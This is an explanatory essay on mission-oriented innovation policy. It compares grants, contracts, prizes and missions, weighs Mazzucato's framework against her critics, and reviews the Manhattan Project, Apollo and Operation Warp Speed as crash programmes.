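# Mission-oriented innovation policy and grand-challenge research funding

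## What a research mission is and how it differs from other research funding

Governments pay for much of the world's scientific research, but scientists mostly decide what it is about. They propose questions, other scientists judge the proposals, and the government funds the ones that score best. Under mission-oriented innovation policy, the government instead chooses a goal first and then funds whatever work seems likely to reach it. A research mission is a publicly funded effort to reach a specific, checkable goal, usually by a stated date, through many coordinated projects. The standard example is Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon in 1969.

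A grand challenge is a broad problem, such as ageing or climate change, from which policymakers draw narrower missions. Providing a blood test for Alzheimer's disease in every clinic by 2036 could be a mission, but ageing itself cannot be, because there is no clear point at which a country has finished dealing with it. The projects that take different routes to a mission's goal make up a portfolio, and whoever runs it expects some of them to fail.

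*Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which governs the Horizon Europe research programme, defines a mission as a portfolio of research and innovation activities meant to reach, within a set time, a measurable goal that no single project could reach alone. The mission must also be relevant to a significant part of the European population.

### Five ways to spend the same money

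Suppose a public funder has $100 million to spend on dementia over ten years. The sum and the projects in this example are invented, but the rules are mostly those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

The funder could run an ordinary grant scheme for investigator-initiated research. Scientists propose their own ideas about dementia, panels of fellow scientists rank the proposals, and the funder pays for the highest-ranked ones until the money runs out. Fifty laboratories might end up with $2 million each, one working on how proteins misfold, another on sleep, another on the health of carers. Some of the work may be excellent, but nobody is responsible for whether the projects together lead to a treatment. Most applications to the NIH are investigator-initiated, and many arrive through "parent announcements", standing invitations broad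 enough to cover most topics.

The funder could instead issue a targeted call. It picks the topic, such as blood tests that detect Alzheimer's disease before symptoms appear, sets aside $30 million and takes applications until a fixed date. Applicants still design their own studies, and the winners receive grants. The NIH's *Types of Award Instruments* lists the grant as the instrument for both investigator-initiated and targeted research, so the legal form of the payment does not depend on who chose the topic.

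The NIH has recently moved away from narrow calls. It had more than 800 funding opportunities open at the start of 2025 and fewer than 500 at the end. Lorsch (2026), in *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape*, gives the agency's reasons. Researchers spent time parsing small differences between similar calls, less wealthy institutions could not change direction fast enough to apply, and some calls drew no applications. Lorsch would keep targeted calls for specific scientific gaps and urgent public health needs. These are an administrator's reasons for a policy already under way, and the post has no figures comparing what narrow calls and broader funding produced.

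A grant supports a question the scientist proposes, even where the funder has restricted the topic. Under a contract, the funder specifies the work itself, such as taking blood samples from 20,000 people over sixty every year for five years and delivering them in a standard format. According to the NIH's *Contracts* guidance, contracts have defined requirements, deliverables and a schedule, and the agency keeps more control over them than over grants. Most research contracts still reimburse the contractor's costs, because neither side can estimate accurately beforehand what the work will take, so the funder carries most of the risk of not getting what it specified.

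A prize moves that risk to the competitors. The funder might promise $50 million to the first team whose test predicts Alzheimer's disease with a given accuracy, and pay nothing until somebody wins. European law calls this an inducement prize because the target is set before the work is done, whereas a recognition prize, like a Nobel, rewards work already done. C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation described a similar arrangement in a comment on Kenneth Arrow's *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps would announce the kind of aircraft it wanted, and companies built prototypes with their own money and flew them at Dayton. The winner got a production contract, and the losers didn't recover what they had spent. This suits companies that can afford to lose, but few university laboratories could spend five years on a blood test on those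 terms.

A mission can use all of these. Suppose a funder declares that by 2036 family doctors will have a cheap blood test that finds Alzheimer's disease five years before symptoms. It pays for grants on candidate markers, a contract for the sample bank and perhaps a prize for lowering the test's price. It also works with the medical regulator and the health service so that doctors will have a reason to order the test. Somebody manages the whole portfolio and can move money from a failing marker to one that looks better. Mariana Mazzucato, in *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (2018), adds that nobody should suffer for an honest failure, since research is too uncertain for every project to work.

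A mission differs from other research funding in its shared goal and coordination, and the form of payment matters much less. Horizon Europe pays for most of its work through ordinary grants but also allows prizes and procurement. The OECD's *Mission-oriented innovation* does not count a lone challenge prize or a general programme of applied research as a mission. Larrue (2021), in *The design and implementation of mission-oriented innovation policies*, also written for the OECD, uses a stricter definition, which excludes even an ambitious research programme if it has no formal link to the later work of bringing an invention to market.

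### Why governments pay for research at all

The usual economic argument for public research money goes back to Arrow and a few contemporaries. Arrow expected private firms to spend too little on research, a problem economists call a market failure. He gave three reasons. First, research is risky, and insuring a firm against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed. Second, the firm that pays for a discovery cannot keep most of its value. If a firm's tests show that a metal withstands great heat, every manufacturer that uses the metal at high temperatures benefits, and so does a rival that goes on to test chemically similar metals. Third, knowledge costs almost nothing to share, so any price that rewards the discoverer also excludes people who could have used it.

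The shortfall should be worst in basic research, whose results are used mainly in other research. Nearly forty years later, the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American government support for computing, reviewed the theoretical objections and also concluded that too little is invested in new knowledge without public money.

If these arguments are right, governments should pay for research, but it doesn't follow that they should fund dementia research ahead of better batteries. Arrow's formal rule was to increase research spending until the last dollar does as much good there as it would elsewhere, though he conceded that hardly anyone could apply it. At most, he hoped governments would adjust total spending after looking at past rates of return. He considered choosing which contracts to award a more serious problem and left it for further study.

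Arrow's analysis does favour some kinds of research over others. If an invention cuts the cost of making something from c to c′, the inventor can charge manufacturers a royalty of at most c − c′, since above that they would go back to the old method. When the saving is modest, the inventor charges the full c − c′, the price to buyers stays at c, and the inventor collects the entire gain. When the saving is very large, the most profitable price falls below c, and buyers keep part of the gain. Private reward therefore falls short of public benefit particularly for big inventions, and Arrow tentatively inferred a bias against them. This gives governments a reason to support radical work, but it doesn't help them choose between radical projects in different fields.

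Better forecasting would not obviously fill the gap either. Richard Nelson, who made a similar case for public funding in 1959, still held in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* that basic research often makes many inventions possible and that nobody can predict their range. A funder that wants a dementia treatment may find that the decisive work came from a laboratory studying something else. Supporters of investigator-initiated research rely heavily on this argument. Arrow advised starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as information comes in, which is also how a mission's portfolio should work once somebody has chosen the problem.

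Mazzucato replies that governments have always chosen directions and should do so openly, creating new markets as well as repairing old ones, an approach she calls market shaping.

### Ergas and the two kinds of technology policy

The word "mission" entered this debate through Henry Ergas's *Does Technology Policy Matter?* (1987), which grouped seven rich economies by what their governments wanted from technology. Governments in the mission-oriented countries (the United States, Britain and France) pursued radical innovations for clearly stated national goals, most of them tied to defence. Those in the diffusion-oriented countries (Germany, Switzerland and Sweden) tried to spread technical ability throughout industry so that ordinary firms could keep adapting. Japan's government combined the two approaches.

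In 1981 defence took 54 per cent of government research spending in the United States, 49 per cent in Britain and 39 per cent in France, all mission-oriented countries, against 9 per cent in Germany, which was diffusion-oriented. Mission-oriented governments concentrated their funding on a few technologies (aerospace, electronics, nuclear energy), with a few agencies making the decisions and a few large firms doing the work. Diffusion-oriented countries put their effort into apprenticeships, industrial standards and shared research laboratories, and left many of the decisions to industry associations. Ergas admitted that this sorting was rough, since he counted American medical research, for example, as diffusion-oriented.

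Ergas then judged the missions on whether they developed the promised product, kept to the original time and cost, and met their aims in commercial markets. No country did very well. Britain probably did worst, and France and the United States had mixed records. Ergas described a "Frankenstein" effect in French agencies, which completed one mission and then invented another to keep themselves going, often in a field they did not understand.

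Ergas also discussed crowding out, the loss of other research because a targeted programme takes its money, people or attention. He thought it was slight in the United States, which had 6.2 research scientists and engineers for every thousand workers, and possibly substantial in Britain, which had 3.9. He inferred this from the size of each country's research workforce and did not count the projects that never went ahead.

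The comparison may reveal little about missions themselves, and Ergas more or less conceded this. British and French policies were broadly similar to American ones, but the results differed greatly. He attributed most of the difference to the United States having a bigger market, scientists who changed jobs more often, and many more firms able to adopt a new technology and sell it.

### Old missions and new ones

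Ergas was writing about fighter aircraft and reactors. In the 1993 Maastricht Memorandum, Luc Soete and Anthony Arundel considered what an environmental mission would look like. Their comparison of the two kinds of mission, which Mazzucato reprints in modified form, has become a common starting point for writing on the subject and is outlined below.

| | Old missions: defence, nuclear, aerospace | New missions: environment and societal challenges |
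|---|---|---|
| Who sets the direction | A small group of experts, in advance | Government, private firms and consumer groups |
| Who controls the work | A central government administration | Many separate bodies |
| Who takes part | A few firms, on a few radical technologies | Many firms, on small improvements as well as radical ones |
| Economic feasibility | Of little concern beside technical achievement | Part of the definition of success |
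| Spread of results | Unimportant, or unwelcome | A central goal |
| Other policies (tax, regulation) | Hardly needed | Vital |

The left column describes programmes that had already happened, while much of the right column describes how the writers thought future programmes should run. The left column also simplifies the history. Ergas had found that American defence agencies shared their results fairly widely, partly because this helped maintain political support for the programmes.

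Still, the table reflects a real difference in what counts as success. A technical mission succeeds when a device, dataset or product exists, while a societal mission succeeds only when conditions in society change, as with healthier soils or climate-neutral cities. For example, a technical mission to develop an accurate blood test for Alzheimer's disease would be complete once the test passed its trials. Cutting the number of people who develop dementia by a third would be a societal mission, and the test might contribute very little if nobody could afford it or if doctors had nothing to offer those who tested positive.

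Mazzucato accepts that societal missions are harder because many groups have to agree on what the problem is, and success usually requires new regulation and changes in behavior. She cites Nelson's question of why a country that could reach the Moon made so little progress against poverty and illiteracy in its own cities. Nelson partly blamed politics, but thought the deeper reason was that science and technology alone could not solve such problems.

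Societal missions are now fashionable, but more programmes use the label than follow the practice. The OECD cites a count of 137 mission-oriented initiatives in 32 countries. Larrue, using a stricter definition, found about 40 that matched it to a significant extent, and few of those had clear, measurable goals with a deadline. Hardly anyone had evaluated them. Goals that nobody can check may appeal to the people who run a programme partly because they protect it from failing publicly.

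Ergas's tests take the goal as given. He thought Britain and France had spent heavily on technologically glamorous projects with little economic relevance, yet such projects could still pass tests of engineering and punctuality. Judging a mission means asking whether the government chose the right problem, what other research the mission displaced, and whether it met its goal on time.

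## Mazzucato's mission framework and its critics

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, has probably done more than anyone to bring research missions back into favour. She advises governments to choose the problem and leave the solution as open as they can. When the European commissioner for research asked how the EU might do this, she wrote *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (Mazzucato, 2018), which sets out criteria for choosing missions and rules for running them. The five Horizon Europe missions grew out of that advice.

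### Making markets as well as mending them

Mazzucato thinks that very little of what governments have done for technology fits the market-failure approach to public research. Under that approach, officials estimate the costs and benefits of filling a gap left by the market, and someone later checks whether the estimate was right. In 1961, for example, there was no market in Moon landings for NASA to correct.

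Her alternative, market shaping, relies on firms investing where they expect growth. If a government commits money to a new field for years, firms have a reason to expect growth there and may invest their own money too, an effect economists call crowding in. *Putting value creation back into "public value"* (Mazzucato and Ryan-Collins, 2022) went further and described public bodies as creating value themselves, a role conventional economics assigns to private firms.

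One of Mazzucato's examples is publicly owned development banks, which more than tripled their investment in clean energy between 2007 and 2012. In 2013 they put more into deploying renewables than private investors did. Governments can evidently lead such investment, but private banks had cut their lending after the financial crisis, and the figures don't show how much private money followed the public money.

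### From a challenge to a project

Mazzucato (2017), in *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policy*, warned against letting industrial strategy become a list of sectors to support. Climate change is a problem for farming and transport as well as for energy companies, so a government that starts from the energy sector will miss much of it.

Mazzucato starts from a grand challenge, which politicians choose with the public's help and break into missions. Each mission involves several sectors, and people in those sectors propose the projects. She puts missions at this middle level because a challenge is too broad to act on, while a single project rarely affects the challenge by itself. Horizon 2020, the EU research programme then running, had named seven societal challenges, but officials still judged its impact project by project.

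She gives five criteria for a good mission:

1. It is bold, and it matters to a large part of the European population. It need not be popular.
2. It has a deadline and a target that people can check. The target can be yes-or-no, like a Moon landing, or a number, like a percentage cut in emissions.
3. It is ambitious but feasible, "at least in theory", in the time allowed, and it calls for research that private firms would probably not do anyway.
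4. It needs several scientific disciplines and several industries, and it brings in public bodies and charities as well as companies.
5. It has more than one possible route to success. Researchers and firms propose the routes, and some of the routes will fail.

The first criterion is less strict than it looks, because meeting it can depend on how a mission is described. Mazzucato says that a quantum computing mission could have a strong social impact if its sponsors framed it around cyber security or new kinds of health care. The research might be the same without that framing, so a well-written proposal could pass where a duller one for the same work would fail.

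The second criterion is strict. According to the OECD's *Framing missions to set them on the right course*, fewer than 40 per cent of the net zero missions it identified had concrete, measurable targets. Some of the people running missions told the OECD that agreeing on a target, such as what counts as a "net zero city", took a lot of time and argument. The OECD accepts that a mission can start with an imperfect target and a good plan. Mazzucato insists on a target because otherwise nobody can tell whether the mission has succeeded, and this seems right, at least if the imperfect target is never replaced.

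### Plastic in the ocean

Mazzucato works through three examples, which she warns are for teaching and are not finished plans. One starts from the United Nations goal of conserving the oceans. From this she draws a mission to cut the plastic entering the sea by 90 per cent, and to collect more than half of the plastic already there, by 2025. She translates this into keeping at least 7.2 million tonnes out of the sea and collecting at least 2 million tonnes a year from it.

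She then lists the fields that would have to take part, which include chemicals, biotechnology, waste management, design, artificial intelligence and human health. Below them come five projects:

- reusable and biodegradable substitutes for plastic;
- a mechanism that digests plastic, including particles too small to pick up;
- image-recognition software that sorts household and marine waste;
- unmanned stations that remove plastic from the open sea;
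- a collection service that takes packaging back for reuse.

The project teams are supposed to help one another. An ocean station might take years to build, but its engineers could share what they learn with the team working on digestion. That team might then deploy a simpler system first, perhaps a set of nets spread over a wide area.

Mazzucato recommends "stage-gate" funding, under which a team gets its next payment only after reaching a milestone. Going beyond her account, suppose the station's builders receive a first grant to show that a prototype can survive a winter at sea and collect 50 tonnes. If the prototype sinks in January, the mission's manager can move the money to the nets and share the data with the other teams.

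The example also shows how hard it is to choose a target. If 7.2 million tonnes is 90 per cent of the flow, about 8 million tonnes must enter the sea each year, which is roughly the figure scientists usually give for the whole world. The EU could therefore do everything right inside its borders and still miss the target. Mazzucato mentions regulation and says the mission would fit the EU's existing plastics strategy, but all five of her projects are new technologies or services, and none would provide rubbish collection to coastal towns in countries that lack it.

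Mazzucato's dementia example has a different problem, in how it measures progress. The mission is to halve the human burden of dementia by 2030, which she defines as halving the disease's progression in patients. She suggests counting the patients who are at an earlier clinical stage and recording the average age at diagnosis. Both numbers would change if doctors diagnosed people sooner, even if nobody's disease slowed down. A funder who paid by these milestones could therefore pay for a lot of testing without getting any treatment.

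### Picking the willing

Opponents of industrial policy have long said that governments are bad at picking winners. Mazzucato replies that a government has to pick a direction but need not pick a firm or an industry. It can pick "the willing", meaning any organisation prepared to work on the problem. She agrees with the opponents that support for chosen sectors attracts lobbyists, and gives the example of the patent box, a tax break on income from patents, which has done little to increase research.

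Officials still have to choose among those willing to take part, and Mazzucato admits that this produces some winners and many losers. Under President Obama, the US Department of Energy backed a $500 million loan to Solyndra, a solar company, and a $465 million loan to Tesla. Solyndra failed, and the press treated its failure as proof that governments shouldn't back companies this way. Mazzucato answers that any venture capitalist has many failures like Solyndra for each success like Tesla.

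A venture capitalist who invests in Tesla owns part of the company, whereas a lender is owed only repayment with interest. If Solyndra repaid nothing, the government needed $965 million back from its $465 million loan to Tesla to break even on the two loans, far more than any ordinary interest rate would bring in. Mazzucato recognizes this problem and wants governments to take shares or royalties in what they fund, or to cap the price of drugs that public research made possible. The public's gains would then offset its losses, provided some of the government's choices turn out to be very valuable.

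Mazzucato also wants evaluation to change, because she thinks that conventional cost-benefit analysis, done beforehand, would stop almost any bold mission. She wants managers to publish progress as it happens and to judge each proposal partly by what it adds to the portfolio. They could raise the budget if a little more money might make the mission succeed, and redefine or end the mission if the evidence suggested it was failing. This takes expert staff. She points to DARPA and ARPA-E, the American agencies for high-risk defence and energy research, as organisations that welcome risk, and she favours bringing leading scientists into government for a few years at a time.

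### The Moon, the ghetto and the missing customer

Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the Moon did so little for its own ghettos, which is an awkward question for anyone who wants to use missions on social problems. He returned to it more than thirty years later in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011), noting that medicine had learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple people, while schools had made little progress in how they teach children.

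Mazzucato takes Nelson's point about the limits of technology to mean that a mission should include sociologists, economists and political scientists. But Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024) emphasize Nelson's second explanation in *Seven reasons why mission-oriented innovation policies seldom work in practice*. They quote him as saying that politics mattered less than the fact that "given existing knowledge, there were no clear paths to a solution."

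This is harder to answer. If nobody knows how to teach children to read much faster, putting an engineer and a sociologist on the same team doesn't supply that knowledge. The team might discover a method, and a government might well fund the attempt, but it would have no sensible basis for promising a result by 2036. Mazzucato's third criterion, that a mission be "feasible, at least in theory", should exclude such cases. But the criterion is easy to satisfy, and a minister with an attractive goal will usually find someone to say that the goal meets it.

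Nelson also helped write the best-known argument against copying Apollo. *Technology policy and global warming*, a 2010 journal essay by Mowery, Nelson and Martin, responded to calls for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme for the climate. The three shared the worry about the climate and wanted a strong government technology policy, but they objected to these models because the government had been the only real customer in both projects. NASA paid for the Moon rocket and flew it, so the project did not depend on households buying the technology.

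A new source of energy has to replace something that already works. Its first versions are usually expensive and unreliable, while the old technology has decades of operating experience behind it. The price of coal or oil also leaves out the damage from burning it, so the new technology looks even worse. A research programme could therefore succeed and still produce something hardly anyone buys. Mowery and colleagues wanted a price on carbon, with subsidies for early users, as Germany had given for rooftop solar panels. Early use matters because engineers improve a technology by watching people run it. Barrett (2009), an environmental economist, likewise argued that one government deploying one new technology could not solve climate change.

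They also wanted steady funding. US government spending on energy research passed $10 billion a year (in 1992 dollars) around 1980, but had fallen below $4 billion by the late 1990s as oil became cheap and politicians lost interest. This decline gave private investors little reason to rely on the next programme.

Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, extended the argument to disease, urban growth and other problems. The Manhattan and Apollo projects could end once the technology worked, but most of these problems need long-term effort and a good deal of private money. They thought agricultural research was a more useful comparison than the space program, because its users are private farmers. In the United States, individual states make most decisions about which agricultural projects to fund, and farmers have considerable influence over those decisions.

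Mazzucato cites both papers and accepts much of their argument, including the need to pay as much attention to users as to inventors. She and these critics disagree less about whether Apollo is a template for climate policy than the titles of their papers suggest.

Mazzucato's five criteria do not yet reflect this agreement. None of them requires a mission to identify who will adopt the result, or why. A mission could meet all five and still produce biodegradable packaging that goes unsold because it costs twice as much as plastic.

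### The case against missions

*Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024) is the broadest critique of the framework, with sixteen chapters and an introduction by the editors. Its main case studies cover foreign aid and nation-building, American efforts to end homelessness, and Brazil's attempt to create a shipbuilding industry.

In their shorter article, Henrekson and colleagues maintain that missions cannot solve "wicked" problems, which are complex, uncertain and spread over many areas of policy. The OECD, however, recommends missions for wicked problems in particular, because ordinary policies have already failed there, though it concedes that the same features make missions harder to carry out. The OECD runs a unit that helps governments design missions, so its support is unsurprising, but it also blames a "mission policy fad" for some bureaucratic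 missions of doubtful value. It advises governments to decide on the problem before asking whether a mission is the right tool.

Henrekson and colleagues also overstate Foray, Mowery and Nelson's position by citing them as saying that missions are the wrong approach to today's problems. Foray and colleagues rejected the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as models, but added that mission-oriented research programmes "can be of great value" if their designers fit them to the problem.

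Henrekson and colleagues first argue that governments lack the knowledge to design missions. Brazilian politicians, for example, backed shipbuilding without understanding that domestic firms lacked the skills to compete. This is a poor test of Mazzucato's framework, because Brazil chose an industry and she tells governments not to. The American homelessness programme is a better test. As Henrekson and colleagues summarise the chapter on it, the programme had political consensus, a large increase in money and methods that its designers believed had good evidence behind them. The number of homeless people still hardly changed, and officials kept postponing and revising the goals.

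Mazzucato would reply that a government need not know the answer, because it funds many approaches and learns which ones work. This argument is strong where at least one approach is likely to work and failure shows up quickly. For example, a test in seawater would show whether a plastic-eating enzyme works there. The argument is weaker for homelessness, where results take years and nobody can be sure what caused them. However, homelessness programmes and foreign aid mostly deliver services, so their failures are only limited evidence about missions to fund research.

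The history of British research raises a more specific doubt about coordination. Mowery and colleagues found that British medical research did well with funding from a research council, the health service, charities and drug companies. Attempts to coordinate the public funders mostly failed, which Mowery and colleagues consider an advantage because each funder kept trying its own approach. Agricultural research had fewer funders and a much worse record. The two fields also differed in other ways, above all in the strength of the companies that could use the results. Still, a single manager with one view of the portfolio could easily end a line of research that another funder would have continued.

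According to Henrekson and colleagues, Mazzucato's book *Mission Economy* (2021) rejects public choice theory, which treats politicians and officials as pursuing their own interests, on the ground that it lacks empirical support. They call this naive. A mission calls for government to work closely with established companies and trade unions, which will try to shape it to suit their own interests. In Brazil, the unions helped win support for domestic suppliers that could not compete abroad.

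Their case doesn't depend on accepting public choice theory. Mowery and colleagues, who want more public research on energy, found the same thing in American programmes for cars and "clean coal". Where established firms dominated the agenda, research tended to shift towards small improvements in what they already sold. Picking the willing may make this worse, because the firms most willing to join are often those with the most to gain. Henrekson and colleagues cite research finding that companies that regularly seek and win subsidies are less productive than others, although this may be because weak companies need subsidies more.

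Mazzucato offers two defences against the lobbying objection, but neither refutes it. She argues, plausibly, that a narrowly defined mission is harder to capture than a vague one. She also wants the public to help choose missions, but her favourite modern example, Germany's shift to renewable energy (the Energiewende), is less reassuring. It grew out of decades of green campaigning, and she reports that 90 per cent of Germans supported its aims. These included cutting carbon emissions and closing every nuclear power station by 2022. Nuclear stations emit almost no carbon while they run, so closing them made it harder to cut emissions. Public support was not evidence that the government had chosen its targets well.

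Mazzucato answers the charge that governments prolong failing programmes by proposing stage gates and the power to end a mission. This is sound in principle, but she weakens it by holding that a mission which misses its goal may still be a partial success if its discoveries benefit the rest of the economy. She also warns against ending missions too early, because nobody can predict those discoveries. Since almost any large research programme produces some useful discoveries, a manager who wants to continue can almost always make a case, as the self-perpetuating French agencies Ergas described could have done.

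Someone also has to supply the evidence for ending a mission. Mazzucato regrets that public bodies hire outsiders to evaluate their programmes, and wants more of that expertise inside government. A chapter in the critics' book found that innovation agencies describe their own work too favourably and ignore less flattering evaluations. Outside consultants may be no better, since Henrekson and colleagues also cite a study in which agencies relied on favourable but poorly supported external reviews. The obvious remedy is an evaluator whom the agency neither employs nor selects, with authority to recommend closing the mission. Mazzucato doesn't propose one, which leaves the objection unanswered.

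Henrekson and colleagues' alternative to missions is less convincing. They want governments to set good general rules, ensure a level playing field, and let entrepreneurs experiment. This works for products that people will pay for. But nobody pays for a cleaner patch of open ocean, so entrepreneurs would mostly leave the plastic there even under those rules. A tax on packaging would give them a reason to use less of it, and so would a well-designed mission, though the tax would be simpler to administer.

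The last objection is that supporters of missions count the successes and ignore the cost. Mazzucato names the National Institutes of Health among her classic mission-oriented agencies, and cites research that credits it with much of the funding behind about 75 per cent of the most innovative drugs. But most applications to the NIH are investigator-initiated, and Foray and colleagues note that the biomedical scientists who have traditionally run it favoured basic research. Those drugs are therefore at least as good an argument for investigator-initiated research as for missions. Similarly, by Mazzucato's own account, the internet came from scientists who wanted their computers to share a network, and nobody had set it as a goal. Unplanned by-products like this are a reason to fund research generously, but they don't show that governments choose good goals.

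The critics select their cases too. They describe their three main case studies as failed missions and acknowledge that their conclusions rest mainly on particular examples. Their closest approach to a neutral count is a chapter that reviews studies of 49 other missions, a third of which researchers had judged successful. That would be a respectable rate for projects in a portfolio, where one good result can make up for several bad ones, but a country runs only a handful of missions at a time and cannot spread its risk in the same way.

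Henrekson and colleagues report that the missions in that third were all judged successful without an assessment of their actual costs or of what else the money could have done. Mazzucato's complaint about cost-benefit analysis doesn't answer this objection. She may be right that nobody can calculate the value of a bold mission in advance, but a government can still compare costs and results afterwards, including the research it gave up. This is the critics' strongest objection, and it applies even to missions that reach their targets. For example, Sweden, then a country of about eight million people, set out to build a million homes in ten years and did so. A report for Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, called the programme "broadly successful", and Mazzucato agreed. But strict rent control stayed in place, many of the new homes were built with little regard for what residents wanted,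 and Sweden still had a housing shortage.

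## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

Supporters of mission-oriented policy usually point to three American crash programmes. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, Apollo put people on the Moon, and Operation Warp Speed paid for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Each quickly produced what the government wanted. But all three were technical missions, and scientists had answered most of the basic questions before large-scale funding began.

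### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists soon realised that each split might release particles able to split more atoms, setting off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. But they lacked suitable fuel. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the explosion. The useful form, uranium-235, is hard to separate from it because the two are chemically almost identical. The alternative was plutonium, which engineers would have to make in a reactor, and nobody had yet built one.

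The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency that the engineer Vannevar Bush ran for President Roosevelt, managed the early work on the atomic bomb. According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), Bush's colleagues disagreed about whether fission had any military use, and at first they spent only a few hundred thousand dollars on research. When Bush asked Roosevelt for a decision in October 1941, he warned that the case for a bomb rested on laboratory data alone, but Roosevelt told him to proceed.

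Nobody could tell which way of making fuel would work on a large scale, so OSRD paid for all of them. By May 1942 it had five running roughly level:

- centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards;
- gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through porous barriers that lighter atoms cross slightly faster;
- electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to bend the paths of light and heavy atoms by different amounts;
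- reactors that use graphite to help turn uranium into plutonium;
- reactors that use heavy water for the same purpose.

The scientists in charge feared that Germany was ahead, so they proposed building pilot plants for all five methods of producing fissile material before any had been shown to work. In December 1942 the Chicago group achieved the first controlled chain reaction, in a graphite reactor that would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. By the following spring the managers had dropped centrifuges, and they dropped heavy water soon after. On 1 May 1943 OSRD handed its contracts to the Army, where Brigadier General Leslie Groves turned the research groups into an engineering and production effort.

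The three remaining routes all contributed. Engineers ended up running the uranium methods in series, with diffusion plants feeding partly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant. Having a second option also saved the plutonium bomb program. In 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory discovered that its gun-type design would fizzle with plutonium from a reactor, and it switched to an implosion design that a smaller group had been studying. The Army tested that design in July 1945 and dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki the following month.

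The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 prices. This was about fifteen times the original estimate of about $148 million. At its peak, the project took 1 per cent of federal spending. Congress could hardly object, since in February 1944 its leaders had approved effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for, which no peacetime mission can expect.

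The project succeeded, but Groves needed the quickest way to enrich uranium, which was not the best in the long run. After the war, centrifuges became the standard method because they use far less electricity than diffusion. Germany had also surrendered two months before the first test, and its scientists had never come close to a bomb. The project's original reason had gone by the time it reached its technical goal, but nobody in charge treated that as grounds for stopping.

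### Apollo

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human in April 1961, and Kennedy wanted a contest that the United States could win. The United States had by then flown only one person in space, on a fifteen-minute flight that did not reach orbit.

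The science behind Apollo was much further along than the hardware. Newton's laws were enough to plot the route, and engineers already had working rockets, but they needed a far bigger one, a guidance computer, a spacecraft, and a way to land on the Moon and return.

NASA considered three ways of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. In direct ascent, one very large rocket would send a complete spacecraft to the lunar surface and home again. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, several smaller rockets would launch the parts of a spacecraft, which would join up before leaving for the Moon. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main spacecraft would circle the Moon while a small lander took two of the three astronauts down to the surface.

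Many NASA engineers disliked lunar-orbit rendezvous at first because the lander would have to rejoin the main spacecraft a quarter of a million miles from Earth, and nobody had yet brought two spacecraft together. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, campaigned for it because it saved so much weight. The lander could leave the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home in lunar orbit, so a single Saturn V rocket could launch everything. NASA chose this plan in July 1962, although Kennedy's science adviser objected, and practised rendezvous in Earth orbit during its two-man Gemini flights.

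For Apollo, NASA compared the main ways to reach the Moon on paper but built hardware for only one, because two complete systems would have been prohibitively expensive. Instead, it paid for extra attempts by ordering fifteen Saturn V rockets. Apollo 11 used the sixth, so if that landing had failed, Apollo 12 could have tried again before the end of 1969.

James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, relied mainly on private contractors. *Moonshot*, a 2023 working paper by the economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, describes how contractors' employment on NASA work rose from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, when NASA itself employed 34,300 people. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's total cost at $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 prices. In 1966, the peak year, Apollo accounted for 2.2 per cent of federal spending, more than double the Manhattan Project's peak share.

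A fire during a launch-pad test killed three astronauts in January 1967, and NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968. Apollo 11 still landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before the end-of-decade deadline. NASA made five more landings, the last in December 1972. The programme's official goals also included exploring the Moon scientifically and learning to work there, but political support faded once the United States had won the race. By the mid-1970s NASA's spending was less than half its peak.

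### Operation Warp Speed

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, with the stated goal of delivering 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. The health and defence departments ran it jointly. Moncef Slaoui, who had led vaccine research at GlaxoSmithKline, was its chief scientific adviser, and General Gustave Perna handled operations. The budget began at about $10 billion and grew to as much as $18 billion by the end of the year. The higher figure was roughly 0.3 per cent of federal spending, though pandemic relief had raised the total.

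Slaoui's team had the same difficulty as Bush, since nobody knew which kind of vaccine would work. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the programme deliberately backed vaccines that provoke immunity in different ways. The programme considered four of these "platforms" and ended up with six vaccines on three of them. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives cells the instructions for making a viral protein. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca put the instructions inside a harmless virus. Novavax and Sanofi injected the protein itself.

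Funding several vaccines at once raises the chance that at least one will work. If each of the six vaccines had a 40 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all would fail would be 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent, leaving a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice their chances were less independent, because all six targeted the virus's spike protein and might all have failed if it had been a poor target.

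Operation Warp Speed saved most of its time in manufacturing. A company normally waits for trial results before mass-producing a vaccine, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed paid for production while the trials were running and accepted that it might have to throw the doses away. Companies also overlapped some trial phases and ran some at the same time as animal studies, as GAO noted in its online tracker.

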